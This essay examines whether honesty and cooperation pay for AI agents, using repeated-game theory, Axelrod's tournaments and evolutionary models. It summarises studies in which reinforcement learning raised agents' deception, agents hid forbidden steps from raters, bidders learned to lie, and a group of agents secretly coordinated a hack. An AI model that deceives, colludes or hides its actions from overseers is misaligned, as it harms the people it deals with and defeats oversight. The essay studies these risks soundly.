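# Whether honesty and cooperation pay for AI agents in repeated and multi-agent settings

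## The claim that honesty and cooperation pay

Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have long asked whether a self-interested party does better by telling the truth and keeping its agreements or by lying and cheating. Evolutionary biologists ask much the same about animals. The question now also applies to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Developers train these agents by rewarding them for success, and the agents increasingly deal with people and with each other.

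Training that rewards only outcomes strengthens every trait that makes success more likely, and deceit and betrayal sometimes do. Agents trained this way may therefore deceive and betray others wherever that works. A common reply is that agents do best by being honest and cooperative when they meet repeatedly, remember past encounters and talk to each other, so the same training should favor ethical conduct.

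### How training on outcomes can teach deceit

The training method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. After the agent acts, a reward function, usually code written by the developers, returns a number. The learning algorithm then makes actions followed by higher reward more probable. Over many repetitions, the policy moves toward the behavior with the largest expected total reward. Many versions also train a value function, an estimate of future reward that the agent uses to evaluate plans it has not yet tried.

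Suppose an agent sells software subscriptions and receives a reward of 1 for each sale and 0 otherwise. It makes a sale in 50% of conversations when it describes the product accurately, and in 60% when it makes a false claim about one feature. The false claim averages a reward of 0.6 instead of 0.5, so training shifts the policy toward it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the reward for a sale is the same whether or not the agent was honest. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes this process in language models, which found some exploits by chance, received a reward, and then used the strategy more.

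David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, propose rewards of this kind for future systems. They want agents to learn mainly from measurable signals in the world, such as profit, sales, likes and exam results, with user feedback adjusting the mix. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes their plan at length to argue against it in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025).

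Some direct evidence supports the worry. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) studied language-model agents in role-play, web shopping and question answering by search. The models deceived in role-play and shopping before any further training, and reinforcement learning for task success then raised the deception rate to nearly 100% in all three tasks. The paper attributes this to the raters' limited view, since people rarely inspect everything an agent did and the agent gains by taking helpful but forbidden steps out of their sight. A training method designed to account for this brought deception close to zero. In shopping and search, it also produced more successes within the rules than any rival method. In role-play, however, the honest agents confessed every error, and the reward model, a trained program that grades answers, gave them low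 scores.

Other results are weaker. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), the model deceived 51% of the time before any extra training. Further training toward the business's interest raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in an experiment of this modest scale. One variant that pushed toward honesty cut the rate to 40%. Outcome reward can teach deceit, but how much depends on the task, the amount of training and, above all, what the grader can observe.

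### The reply in premises

Defenders of the reply accept that training selects for success. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris give the general principle that we should expect an AI to have whichever cognitive patterns, including motives, lead to behavior that gets those patterns selected. The dispute is over which behavior does that. The reply has the following steps.

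1. Agents interact repeatedly, with the same partners or with partners who hear about them.
2. Past conduct is visible to those who decide whether to deal with an agent.
3. Others reward good conduct and punish bad conduct.
4. Honest and cooperative policies therefore earn more than deceitful and selfish ones.
5. Training, or competition between agents, therefore selects honest and cooperative policies.

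Byrnes attributes one version of this claim to the writer Matthew Barnett and another to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and answers both in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with the range of human abilities). Barnett's version is that laws and markets make it profitable for even a callous AI to behave well. Patel's is that groups of sincerely nice agents outcompete groups whose members keep betraying each other.

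The AI researcher Beren Millidge stated the claim more fully in a December 2025 talk, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). Millidge argues that competition produced human kindness because people who band together overpower people who fight alone, and that anger and envy help hold groups together by driving members to punish cheats. A society of many AIs might converge on similar values for similar reasons. Millidge attaches conditions beyond the premises above. The agents need memory, reputation, means of communication, and some way to police defectors. They need roughly equal power, since a party far stronger than all the others can ignore their disapproval. Their interests must leave room for mutual gain, and they must be unable to calculate, case by case, exactly when cheating would succeed.

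An environment can have repetition and lack the rest. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had language-model agents compete for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each bidder knew its own true abilities, and a client model chose between bids on the strength of the public statements alone. After a session, a bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. In the condition that permitted deception, the win rate of one model, Qwen3-Max-Preview, rose from 12% to 56% after the rewriting, and its count of false claims per session rose too. Another model checked the claims against the private profiles, but its findings never reached the client. The bidding was repeated and past conduct stayed invisible, so premise 1 held without premise 2, and the agents got better at lying. (Sheer quantity of lying was no help. Before any rewriting, bidders with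 explicit permission to deceive lied more densely than bidders without it, and won about as rarely.)

### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the work on whether cooperation pays starts from one small game. A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, yet all do worse if all do so. The prisoner's dilemma is the version with two players. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect, which means to take the selfish action. With the usual numbers, a player's own points are:

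| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Player defects** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defection is better in both cases, so a player who wants points defects. The partner reasons the same way, so both end with 1 point when both could have had 3. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A player who switched to cooperation alone would drop from 1 point to 0.

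*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the dilemma depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes. The players need not be selfish in the everyday sense. Two charities devoted to different diseases can face these payoffs when they spend money outbidding each other for the same donors. Giving AI agents kind goals would not remove the dilemma if the goals differed.

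What might change the result is a future, in which a partner can answer betrayal with betrayal. How likely that future must be, and how likely cheating is to come to light, are questions with exact answers in the theory of repeated games. But even where repetition makes cooperation profitable, "cooperation pays" can mean any of three things:

- Cooperation is the best choice for a rational agent, given how the others will respond.
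- Cooperative strategies spread in a population whose members copy success.
- A learning algorithm that starts from trial and error finds its way to cooperation.

Steady cooperation earns more than constant defection against a partner who plays tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Over ten rounds of the game, two tit for tat players earn 30 points each. A player who always defects against tit for tat earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14.

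A single tit-for-tat player in a population that always defects earns nothing in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9, while two defectors playing each other earn 10 each. Cooperation therefore cannot spread from a single player, although everyone would earn more if it were already widespread.

A learning algorithm may fail to reach cooperation even when there is a proof that rational players can sustain it. Early in training, its partner is also a beginner and acts more or less at random. Against a partner who cooperates half the time whatever happens, defecting earns an average of 3 points a round and cooperating earns 1.5. Agents therefore learn to defect before any of them has learned to retaliate, and once they all defect, they may never discover that mutual cooperation earns more. A comment under *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, a post by the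 AI researcher Richard Ngo, quotes a general finding that "selfish MARL agents typically fail when faced with social dilemmas" (MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning).

### Honesty and cooperation are separate traits

Honesty and cooperation, which the reply discusses together, are different things, though they often occur together. Honesty means not creating false beliefs in others, and cooperation means giving something up for a joint gain. A shipping company that openly tells its neighbors it will use the new harbor wall and pay nothing toward it is honest, but it defects. The members of a price-fixing cartel cooperate, because each passes up the profit it could make by undercutting the others, but they lie when they tell their customers that rising costs forced the price increase. Cooperation within a group at the expense of people outside it is collusion, and it often depends on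 lies.

AI agents show the same split. *When Agents Collude* (2026) compared single language-model agents with groups under four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and five kinds of pressure. The groups sustained deception at higher rates, and the gap was widest under existential pressure. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation describes several incidents outside the laboratory from the past year. In one, a swarm of OpenAI agents worked well together, secretly coordinating to hack another company. An experiment that finds AI agents cooperating is therefore poor evidence that they would be truthful to outsiders.

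Commenters on Ngo's post disagreed about whether training many agents together adds a pressure toward honesty that training one agent lacks. Ngo had suggested that competition with other humans favored deception and hunger for power in our species, and might do so in AI. One commenter replied that honesty arose among humans in the same way, and leaned toward optimism. Another objected that honesty evolved because groups gained when their members could make honest commitments, or when lying put the liar at a disadvantage. This commenter thought a lone agent in a fairly static environment of humans would face no such pressure, so deception would almost certainly outperform honesty. The commenter expected much the same among AIs by default, because there would be no selection between groups. The first commenter thought multi-agent training might supply that selection.

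In support, the objector cited a calculation by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. He considered a rare gene that makes its carrier jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one-in-ten risk of death. If the child is the carrier's own, it has the gene with probability one half, so ten rescues save five copies of the gene on average and lose one. If the child is a first cousin, the gain is very small. A gene for altruism therefore spreads when its benefits go to others who carry it.

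In training, shared reward can encourage cooperation as shared genes do in evolution. Suppose a developer credits each of two agents with the sum of their points. Mutual cooperation then counts 6, one-sided defection 5 and mutual defection 2, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does. An agent also gains nothing by misleading a teammate into a worse choice, because it shares the loss. If each agent keeps only its own points, the original payoffs apply, and adding more agents to the training creates no pressure toward honesty unless they can detect and penalize lies. The objector has the stronger argument for the default case, and the optimist is right about what some training designs could achieve. Neither design covers people, who are not on the team. The optimist also asked whether AIs that evolved honesty would be honest only with other AIs, a question that remained open in the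 thread.

### Instrumental and intrinsic cooperation

If every premise of the reply holds and training does produce agents that cooperate, their cooperation could be instrumental or intrinsic. An agent cooperates instrumentally if it does so only while cooperation serves another goal, and intrinsically if it values cooperation itself, even where defection would go unpunished. In ten rounds against tit for tat, an intrinsic cooperator earns 30. An instrumental cooperator that knows which round is last earns 32 by defecting in that round, and nobody could tell the two apart before then.

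Byrnes observes that people choosing someone to live or work with try hard to find out whether that person's kindness is sincere, because circumstances change and betrayal may one day be profitable. He thinks it is a mistake to expect an agent with reason to cooperate in 95% of situations to cooperate in the other 5% too, and he attributes this mistake to human social instincts. The difference between sincere cooperation and cooperation for gain matters most for AI that people could not punish.

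Yet humans did acquire something like intrinsic honesty from a process that rewarded only reproductive success. The supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares gives the standard explanation, which is that keeping promises builds a reputation, but the benefits come much later, and genes for keeping only the promises that affect one's reputation are hard to evolve. A plain distaste for lying and cheating was easier to evolve. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI training will produce the same shortcut. Millidge likewise treats values as rules of thumb, used because working out the game theory each time would take too much computation. Millidge concedes that an AI with enough computing power might skip the rules and calculate when to defect, though the calculation might show that it never should.

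Patel argues that if groups of sincerely nice agents win, competition should favor intrinsic cooperation, not just instrumental cooperation. Byrnes replies that competition can favor only what already exists. Evolution produced countless variations on the brain's reward function, whereas programmers write an AI's reward function by hand, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to write one that produces sincere concern for others. He adds that advanced AIs could cooperate without kindness, through contracts, by inspecting each other's minds or by merging. He doesn't apply his main criticism to today's language models, because they get most of their behavior from imitating human writing and so inherit much of the ordinary human disposition to be decent. But he suspects that further training with reinforcement learning pushes them away from that disposition.

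## Repeated games: when cooperation is the best reply

The theory of repeated games assumes that each player cares only about its own points, so players cooperate only when it helps them score more. The theory gives the exact conditions under which this happens.

### How likely another round must be

Two players repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. After each round the game continues with probability δ, the continuation probability, and otherwise ends. The average game therefore lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds, which is ten when δ is 0.9. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language-model agents, uses a biased coin flip after every round to decide whether the game continues. Economists often interpret δ as patience instead. A player who values a point in the next round as much as 0.9 points now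 faces the same calculation as a player whose game continues with probability 0.9.

Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the other player defects once and then defecting for good. A player who always cooperates earns R in every round, for an expected total of R/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once earns T in that round and can get at most P in each later one, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is therefore a best reply when

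R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the usual payoffs, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, steady cooperation earns 30 points on average and immediate betrayal earns 14. At δ = 0.3, cooperation earns 4.3 and betrayal 5.4. Waiting to betray does not change which choice earns more, because a player in round 20 has the same expected future as a player in round 1.

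When δ is below 0.5, no strategy can sustain mutual cooperation in every round. A player can always secure P by defecting, so permanent defection is the harshest possible punishment, and if it doesn't deter a player from defecting, no milder punishment will. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a prisoner's dilemma in which permanent defection is the only equilibrium below one half, while many others appear at exactly one half. With the payoffs used here, a less rewarding form of cooperation is possible at lower values of δ. Two players who take turns defecting on each other earn 5 and 0 alternately, and if the penalty for breaking the pattern is permanent defection, neither gains by breaking it as long as δ is at least 0.25.

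Tit for tat, which won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, punishes more mildly than grim trigger and so needs a longer future. A player can defect against it, cooperate in the next round while it retaliates, and then defect again. This earns T and S by turns, for a total of (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation does at least as well when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S),

which is 2/3 with the usual payoffs. At δ = 0.6, for example, a player facing tit for tat expects 7.5 points from cooperating, 6.5 from always defecting and 7.8 from alternating. The gap between the two thresholds depends on the payoffs. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues give to language models, with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, both thresholds are 0.5.

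### Cheating that goes unnoticed

Both results assume that the partner sees every defection. In many dealings the partner doesn't. In an extreme case, the bidding contests of Ying and colleagues, the client never learned which claims were false.

Let q be the detection probability, the chance that a partner notices a given act of cheating and punishes it from the next round on. A cheat earns T now. With probability q the partner notices, and the cheat earns P in every later round. Otherwise the cheat is back where it started and can cheat again. If V stands for the cheat's expected total, then

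V = T + δ[qP/(1 − δ) + (1 − q)V].

Solving for V and comparing it with the honest player's R/(1 − δ) shows that honesty pays when

(T − R)(1 − δ) ≤ δq(R − P).

At δ = 0.9, a player can expect nine more rounds on average. A player exposed as a cheat loses R − P = 2 points in each, or 18 in all. Cheating once gains T − R = 2 points, so it is worth the risk unless the chance of exposure, q, is at least 2/18, or about 0.11. At q = 0.05, a player who cheats until exposed can expect 37.6 points, while an honest player can expect 30.

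| δ | Average number of rounds | Smallest q at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |

In long relationships, even poor detection of cheating is enough to make cooperation the best reply. This is the theory's strongest support for the claim that cooperation pays, but it depends on several assumptions.

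One assumption behind the inequality is that victims cannot infer cheating from their own payoffs. In the basic prisoner's dilemma they can, because a betrayed player receives 0 instead of 3. The inequality fits dealings where the harm appears late or looks like bad luck, as when a customer blames a missing software feature on a faulty installation.

The required q also depends on P, which here means what the cheat earns per round after the partner has caught it. A seller who can reopen under a new name might still make 2.5 points a round after exposure. The loss per round then shrinks from 2 points to 0.5, and the required q at δ = 0.9 rises from 0.11 to 0.44. If exposure causes no loss, no amount of detection makes honesty the better choice. If everyone shuts the cheat out, it earns 0 after exposure, and a q of 0.07 is enough.

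False alarms raise the requirement too. Suppose that in each round the partner wrongly concludes, with probability f, that an honest player has cheated. An honest player then has less to lose by cheating, since punishment may come anyway. With the usual payoffs, the smallest sufficient q rises by 2f. At δ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, q must be at least 0.31.

The inequality also assumes that a partner who notices cheating will want to punish it. This can fail when each player's evidence is private. Wolitzky (2024), in the MIT lecture *Topics in Repeated Games*, shows this with a two-period game. The players first play a prisoner's dilemma, and each then privately receives a good or bad signal of whether both cooperated. In the second period, each picks a good or a bad option. They get 3 points each if both pick the good one, 1 each if both pick the bad one, and nothing if they differ. To deter cheating,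 a player must switch to the bad option after a bad signal.

Wolitzky proves that if the errors in the players' signals are independent, however rare, both players defect in the first period of every equilibrium in which each strictly prefers its own choice to the alternative. Suppose instead that both were sure to cooperate in the first period. A player who received a bad signal would attribute it to error. Because errors are independent, the player would also learn nothing from the signal about what the partner saw, and so nothing about what the partner would do next. The player's best choice would therefore be the same as after a good signal, so it would not punish the partner, who could then cheat safely.

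Cooperation can still survive if the players' signals tend to agree, or if the players can talk publicly about what they saw. Theorists have also built strategies that leave each player indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whatever the partner has observed. These strategies work under quite general private evidence, but Wolitzky doubts that they are realistic, because even the slightest private preference would decide an indifferent player's choice. Public records seem to be a more robust solution, because they inform strangers and let a victim punish without falling out of coordination with everyone else.

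### The folk theorem

Grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma is one case of a much more general result, called the folk theorem because game theorists all knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) gives a version for supergames, which are games repeated without end. If δ is close enough to 1, the players can sustain any outcome that they all prefer to a given equilibrium of the single round. They do this by agreeing to play that equilibrium forever once anyone departs from the preferred outcome.

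Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result to outcomes that some players like less than any single-round equilibrium. Their lower limit is the minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other players can force on someone who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1 point, the same as for mutual defection, so Friedman's version already covers that game. In games where the minimax payoff is lower than the equilibrium payoffs, players can make harsher threats, which makes more outcomes stable.

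A threat deters only if the punishers would want to carry it out. Mutual defection is a credible threat because it is already an equilibrium of the single round. Other punishments may hurt the punisher more than the cheat. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, the punisher loses 2 points a round while the cheat earns nothing. One could threaten reluctant punishers with a longer punishment, and those who must impose that with a longer one still. This works if players care about the distant future as much as the present, but it can break down when δ is below 1 because players then give little weight to far-off punishments. Fudenberg and Maskin solve the problem for two players with a rule that applies after either one deviates. For a fixed number of rounds, each player minimizes the most the other can earn, and then both return to the original arrangement. Any further deviation restarts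 the count.

The folk theorem also allows many outcomes other than cooperation, though people who cite it in favor of cooperation mention them less often. Permanent defection is an equilibrium at every δ, including 0.99, because a player who cooperates with a partner who always defects loses a point in each round without changing the partner's behavior.

Exploitation can also be stable. Suppose player A defects in every other round, starting with the first, while player B always cooperates, and both will defect forever if either breaks the pattern. At δ = 0.9, A expects 40.5 points and B expects 14.2. If B defected from the start, B would get only 10. The best time for B to defect is a round in which A cooperates, but even then defecting earns B 14 points from then on, against 15.8 for keeping to the pattern. Neither player can gain by changing course alone. With these payoffs, the arrangement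 is an equilibrium whenever δ is above about 0.84.

A longer future thus stabilizes bad arrangements as well as good ones. B would rebel at δ = 0.6, but a longer horizon gives B something to lose. Cooperation can be the best reply, but only to partners who reward it. The claim that cooperation pays assumes such partners, and the folk theorem does not show that an agent will have them. It shows that cooperation can be sustained in equilibrium, without predicting that players will cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for repetition, reputation, third-party mediators and contracts. Each makes it possible for rational players to reach any outcome that they all prefer to a given equilibrium of the original game, but the guarantee does not establish that they will reach it.

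Players may also sustain an outcome that is bad for others. In a textbook application of the theorem, a small cartel keeps its prices high under threat of a price war, and the payoff table does not include the customers who pay those prices.

### A known last round

Now suppose the game lasts exactly ten rounds and both players know it. In round 10 there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. In round 9 each player knows that the other will defect in round 10 whatever happens now, so cooperating gains nothing and both defect again. The same argument applies to round 8, and so on back to round 1. Game theorists call this backward induction. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) points out that the argument works for any finite length, so two rational players would defect in every round of a thousand-round game.

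A constant δ blocks the argument because players never know that a round is the last. This is why Tewolde and colleagues consider it crucial that players not know when the repetition ends. The unraveling also requires the length of the game to be common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without limit. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from this condition makes cooperation possible.

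People don't behave as backward induction prescribes. In experiments with a known number of rounds, both players often cooperate for some time and earn more than rational players supposedly can. Kreps and colleagues found that self-interested players can cooperate in this way if they are slightly unsure what kind of player their partner is.

In their main model, one player (call her Column) thinks there is a small probability p that her partner, Row, can play only tit for tat. Otherwise Row is rational and selfish. If Row ever makes a move that tit for tat would not, Column learns that he is rational, and by backward induction both defect to the end. So a rational Row who betrays Column gains in one round and then gets only the payoff from mutual defection.

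If Row imitates tit for tat, Column stays unsure whether he is a tit-for-tat player, and that doubt gives her a reason to cooperate. She could cooperate until Row first defects and then defect for good. If Row is a tit-for-tat player, which has probability p, this gives her mutual cooperation in every remaining round. If he isn't, she loses at most what a single betrayal takes from her. Her expected gain over permanent defection is thus at least p times the benefit of cooperating through all the remaining rounds, minus a fixed loss. By imitating tit for tat, Row earns nearly as much as she does. When enough rounds remain, his payoff from imitating exceeds whatever he could gain from a single betrayal, however small p is.

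Kreps and colleagues derive a bound under which, with the usual payoffs, a rational Row imitates tit for tat as long as more than 2 + 6/p rounds remain. That is 62 rounds for p = 0.1 and 602 for p = 0.01, regardless of the game's total length. In a game of 1,000 rounds with p = 0.1, both players therefore cooperate for at least the first 937, provided they play an equilibrium that cannot be improved for one of them without hurting the other. The bound is loose. In one example, it allows defection in the last ten rounds even when Row is certain to play tit for tat, although defection would actually occur only in the last round. Andreoni and Miller tested the model on people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it appears to predict their behavior well.

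A selfish Row cooperates only for personal gain. Kreps and colleagues show that the result holds even if Column knows that Row is selfish, as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row then keeps pretending not to be selfish, and Column cooperates because she benefits too.

The kind of doubt matters, however. If Row suspects that Column might enjoy mutual cooperation for its own sake, but Column is certain that Row is selfish, both defect throughout. If each has this suspicion about the other, cooperating until near the end is an equilibrium, but so is defecting, and players cooperate only if they expect each other to.

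Fudenberg and Maskin generalized this result by allowing each player a tiny chance of being "crazy" and varying what a crazy player does. They showed that, with the right kind of craziness, almost any outcome the folk theorem allows can be an equilibrium of a long game with a known end. A slight suspicion that one's partner is a stubborn exploiter can support exploitation, just as a slight suspicion that the partner plays tit for tat supports cooperation. So the 1982 answer explains how cooperation can survive a known last round, but cooperation is still only one of many possible equilibria.

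### Many players

Increasing the number of players does little by itself to undermine cooperation. In a public goods game, each player has 1 point to keep or contribute, and the contributions are multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among all players. In the three-player version that Tewolde and colleagues use, everyone earns 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, while a lone holdout earns 2. If the others stop contributing forever after anyone holds out, contributing is a best reply when δ is at least 0.5. With ten players and the same multiplier, the threshold rises to 0.63, and it stays below 0.67 however many players there are. These thresholds apply only if every player sees what all the others do.

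It also depends on the group being willing to punish itself, because the only penalty in this game is to stop contributing, which hurts innocent players as well. Fudenberg and Maskin give an extreme example in which three players always receive identical payoffs. The folk theorem fails there because nobody can hurt a cheat without being hurt equally. The theorem holds for three or more players if their payoffs can vary independently, because the group can then reward those who punished the cheat.

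Visibility is the greater obstacle. In a large group people often see only a total, such as the level of a shared reservoir, and one person's cheating disappears in the noise. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved a limit on what any equilibrium can achieve under noisy observation:

gain from cheating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs].

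Here the gain is what a player would get by departing from the arrangement for one round, and the variance is the variance of that player's own payoffs while everyone keeps to it. Detectability measures how much the departure changes the probabilities of the signals that others see. If an alarm goes off with probability f after honest conduct and q after cheating, detectability is (q − f)²/[f(1 − f)]. It is 0.44 if cheating raises the chance of an alarm from 10% to 30%, but only 0.001 if cheating raises it from 10% to 11%.

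When detectability is very small compared with 1 − δ, the right-hand side is close to zero, so the players can sustain little beyond what they would do in a single round. This holds even if a neutral mediator collects every signal and privately advises each player what to do. When detectability is large compared with 1 − δ and the signals are public, a version of the folk theorem holds.

Suppose each member of a group adds independent noise to a total, and the total is all that anyone sees. One member's cheating then becomes harder to detect roughly in proportion to the size of the group. In a group a thousand times larger, members must expect to keep interacting for about a thousand times longer for cheating to be deterred equally well.

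Cooperation is easier to sustain when people interact in pairs and clearly see what their own partner does. Wolitzky describes a model in which a population is randomly paired in every round, and players don't know whom they are facing and learn nothing about other pairs. They can still sustain cooperation by contagion, where anyone who meets a defector defects against everyone from then on, so a defection spreads through the population and eventually comes back to the person who started it. Because the spread is nearly exponential, the expected number of future rounds has to grow only somewhat faster than the logarithm of the population, which doubles between a thousand people and a million. At any fixed discount factor δ, though, cooperation breaks down once the population is large enough, because the consequences take too long to return to the original defector.

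The threat behind contagion also may not be credible. A patient player who meets a defector early might prefer to keep cooperating for a while to slow the spread, because defecting too would destroy cooperation that the player still benefits from. Milder punishments can make the threat credible. Without that change, one mistaken defection is enough to end cooperation for players who had no part in it.

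If players knew each other's identities and past conduct, they could punish only the offender. Someone would still have to do the punishing, and Tewolde and colleagues observe that players who cooperate with everyone, including defectors, leave that burden to others.

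## Tournaments and evolutionary models: which strategies spread

Almost any arrangement can be an equilibrium of a long game, so theorists need another way to predict which one players will reach. They can let many strategies compete and see which score best, or let the successful ones multiply and see which take over.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 Axelrod asked 14 scientists who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit computer programs that played it. Each program played 200 rounds, with the usual payoffs, against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Axelrod ranked them by total points. Tit for tat, submitted by the mathematician Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and came first. It averaged 504 points a match, compared with the 600 that two programs would each earn if they always cooperated.

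Tit for tat cannot outscore its partner in a match, because it defects only after the partner has. It won Axelrod's first tournament by scoring well with many different partners. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for programs that are never the first to defect, or not until the very end. Axelrod published an analysis of the results, then held a second tournament with 63 programs and matches of undisclosed length. Tit for tat won again. He concluded that a strategy should be nice, retaliate promptly, forgive and be easy to understand.

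Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalyzed the first tournament's scores. The nice programs earned about 600 points from each other, so their order depended on how they did against the other entrants, especially two that Axelrod called kingmakers. Against one of these, Downing, tit for tat earned 597 points, while six of the other seven nice programs earned between 158 and 309.

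Rapoport and colleagues then changed the format. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent each group's winner to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Nice programs won 99.7% of these tournaments, but tit for tat won only 11%. Two others won 30% and 25%. Each of those two had earned 600 points against tit for tat, which got 595, the scores that result from cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two. Nice programs therefore kept their advantage in the new format, but tit for tat lost its lead to nice programs that defected at the known end of the game.

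The second tournament is easier to check because its programs survive. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the repetitions. A more elaborate variant of it by Otto Borufsen, which includes ways to escape cycles of retaliation, won 31%.

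Knight and colleagues also found that this field suited tit for tat unusually well. The programs cooperated in 75% of moves on average, and many entrants, who knew the result of the first tournament, had designed theirs to get along with something like tit for tat. In a field of 272 strategies, including over 200 newer ones, most of the top places went to strategies that computers had optimized automatically, which cooperate with each other and exploit weaker players. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly reports that tit for tat did not win once in 50,000 repetitions of a tournament among 176 strategies.

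### When a move goes wrong

Axelrod's programs always made the move they intended. The table shows what happens when two players, A and B, are cooperating and A defects by mistake. In one case, both play tit for tat. In the other, both play win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after earning T or R and switches after earning P or S. C stands for cooperation and D for defection, with A's move listed first.

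| Round | Two tit for tat players | Two win-stay, lose-shift players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C |
| 2 (A's mistake) | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | C, D | D, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C |

If one of two tit for tat players defects by mistake, each keeps answering the other's last defection. They alternately earn 5 and 0 points, an average of 2.5 a round instead of the 3 they would earn by cooperating. Only another mistake can end this pattern, and it may lead to lasting mutual defection instead. If mistakes keep happening, however rarely, then over a very long game the players spend equal time in all four combinations of moves and average 2.25 points a round, the same as two players tossing coins. When Knight and colleagues introduced errors into 1% of moves in Axelrod's second tournament, cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. Borufsen's program dropped to tenth place but still finished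 ahead of tit for tat.

Generous tit for tat solves the problem by cooperating with some probability g after the partner defects. Too much generosity lets partners exploit it. A partner who defects once gains 2 points, then loses 3 if the strategy retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − g. For a patient partner, defection therefore loses points on average when 3(1 − g) exceeds 2, so g must be below one third. With g just under that limit, a mistake sets off about two retaliations on average before cooperation returns.

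Win-stay, lose-shift recovers faster, in two rounds, but it is a poor defense against a player who always defects, because it keeps switching back to cooperation. With the usual payoffs, the defector alternates between 5 points and 1. That averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation, but since the 5 comes first, defecting earns slightly more in any game that may end. The strategy resists defectors only where these two payoffs add up to less than twice the payoff for mutual cooperation (T + P < 2R), as when each player can give up 1 point to give the other 3.

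### Why cooperation rises and collapses

Evolutionary models let the mix of strategies change. The simplest is replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than the population average become more common and those that earn less become rarer. The change can represent reproduction or people copying whoever does well.

Take a population that contains only tit for tat and constant defection, with random pairing and δ = 0.9. As in ten rounds of the game, tit for tat earns 30 points from its own kind and 9 from defectors, who earn 14 from it and 10 from each other. If x is the share of tit for tat, it grows when

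30x + 9(1 − x) > 14x + 10(1 − x),

which is true whenever x is above 1/17, or about 6%. A lone cooperator fails, but a small group succeeds, and it can be smaller still if its members meet each other more often than chance would bring them together.

Once tit for tat has taken over, selection no longer favors retaliation, because players who cooperate unconditionally earn the same 30 points. Their numbers can then drift upward by chance. Mistakes speed this up, because unconditional cooperators don't get into feuds. But a defector earns 50 points from each of them, so when they exceed about 44% of the population, a rare defector averages more than 30 and defection spreads. Defection first eliminates the unconditional cooperators. If few tit for tat players remain by then, cooperation collapses until another small group restarts it.

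A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no pure strategy, meaning one that never randomizes, is evolutionarily stable when the game is likely enough to continue. Tit for tat seems to resist any single kind of defector, but it can fail when two kinds of newcomer are present at once.

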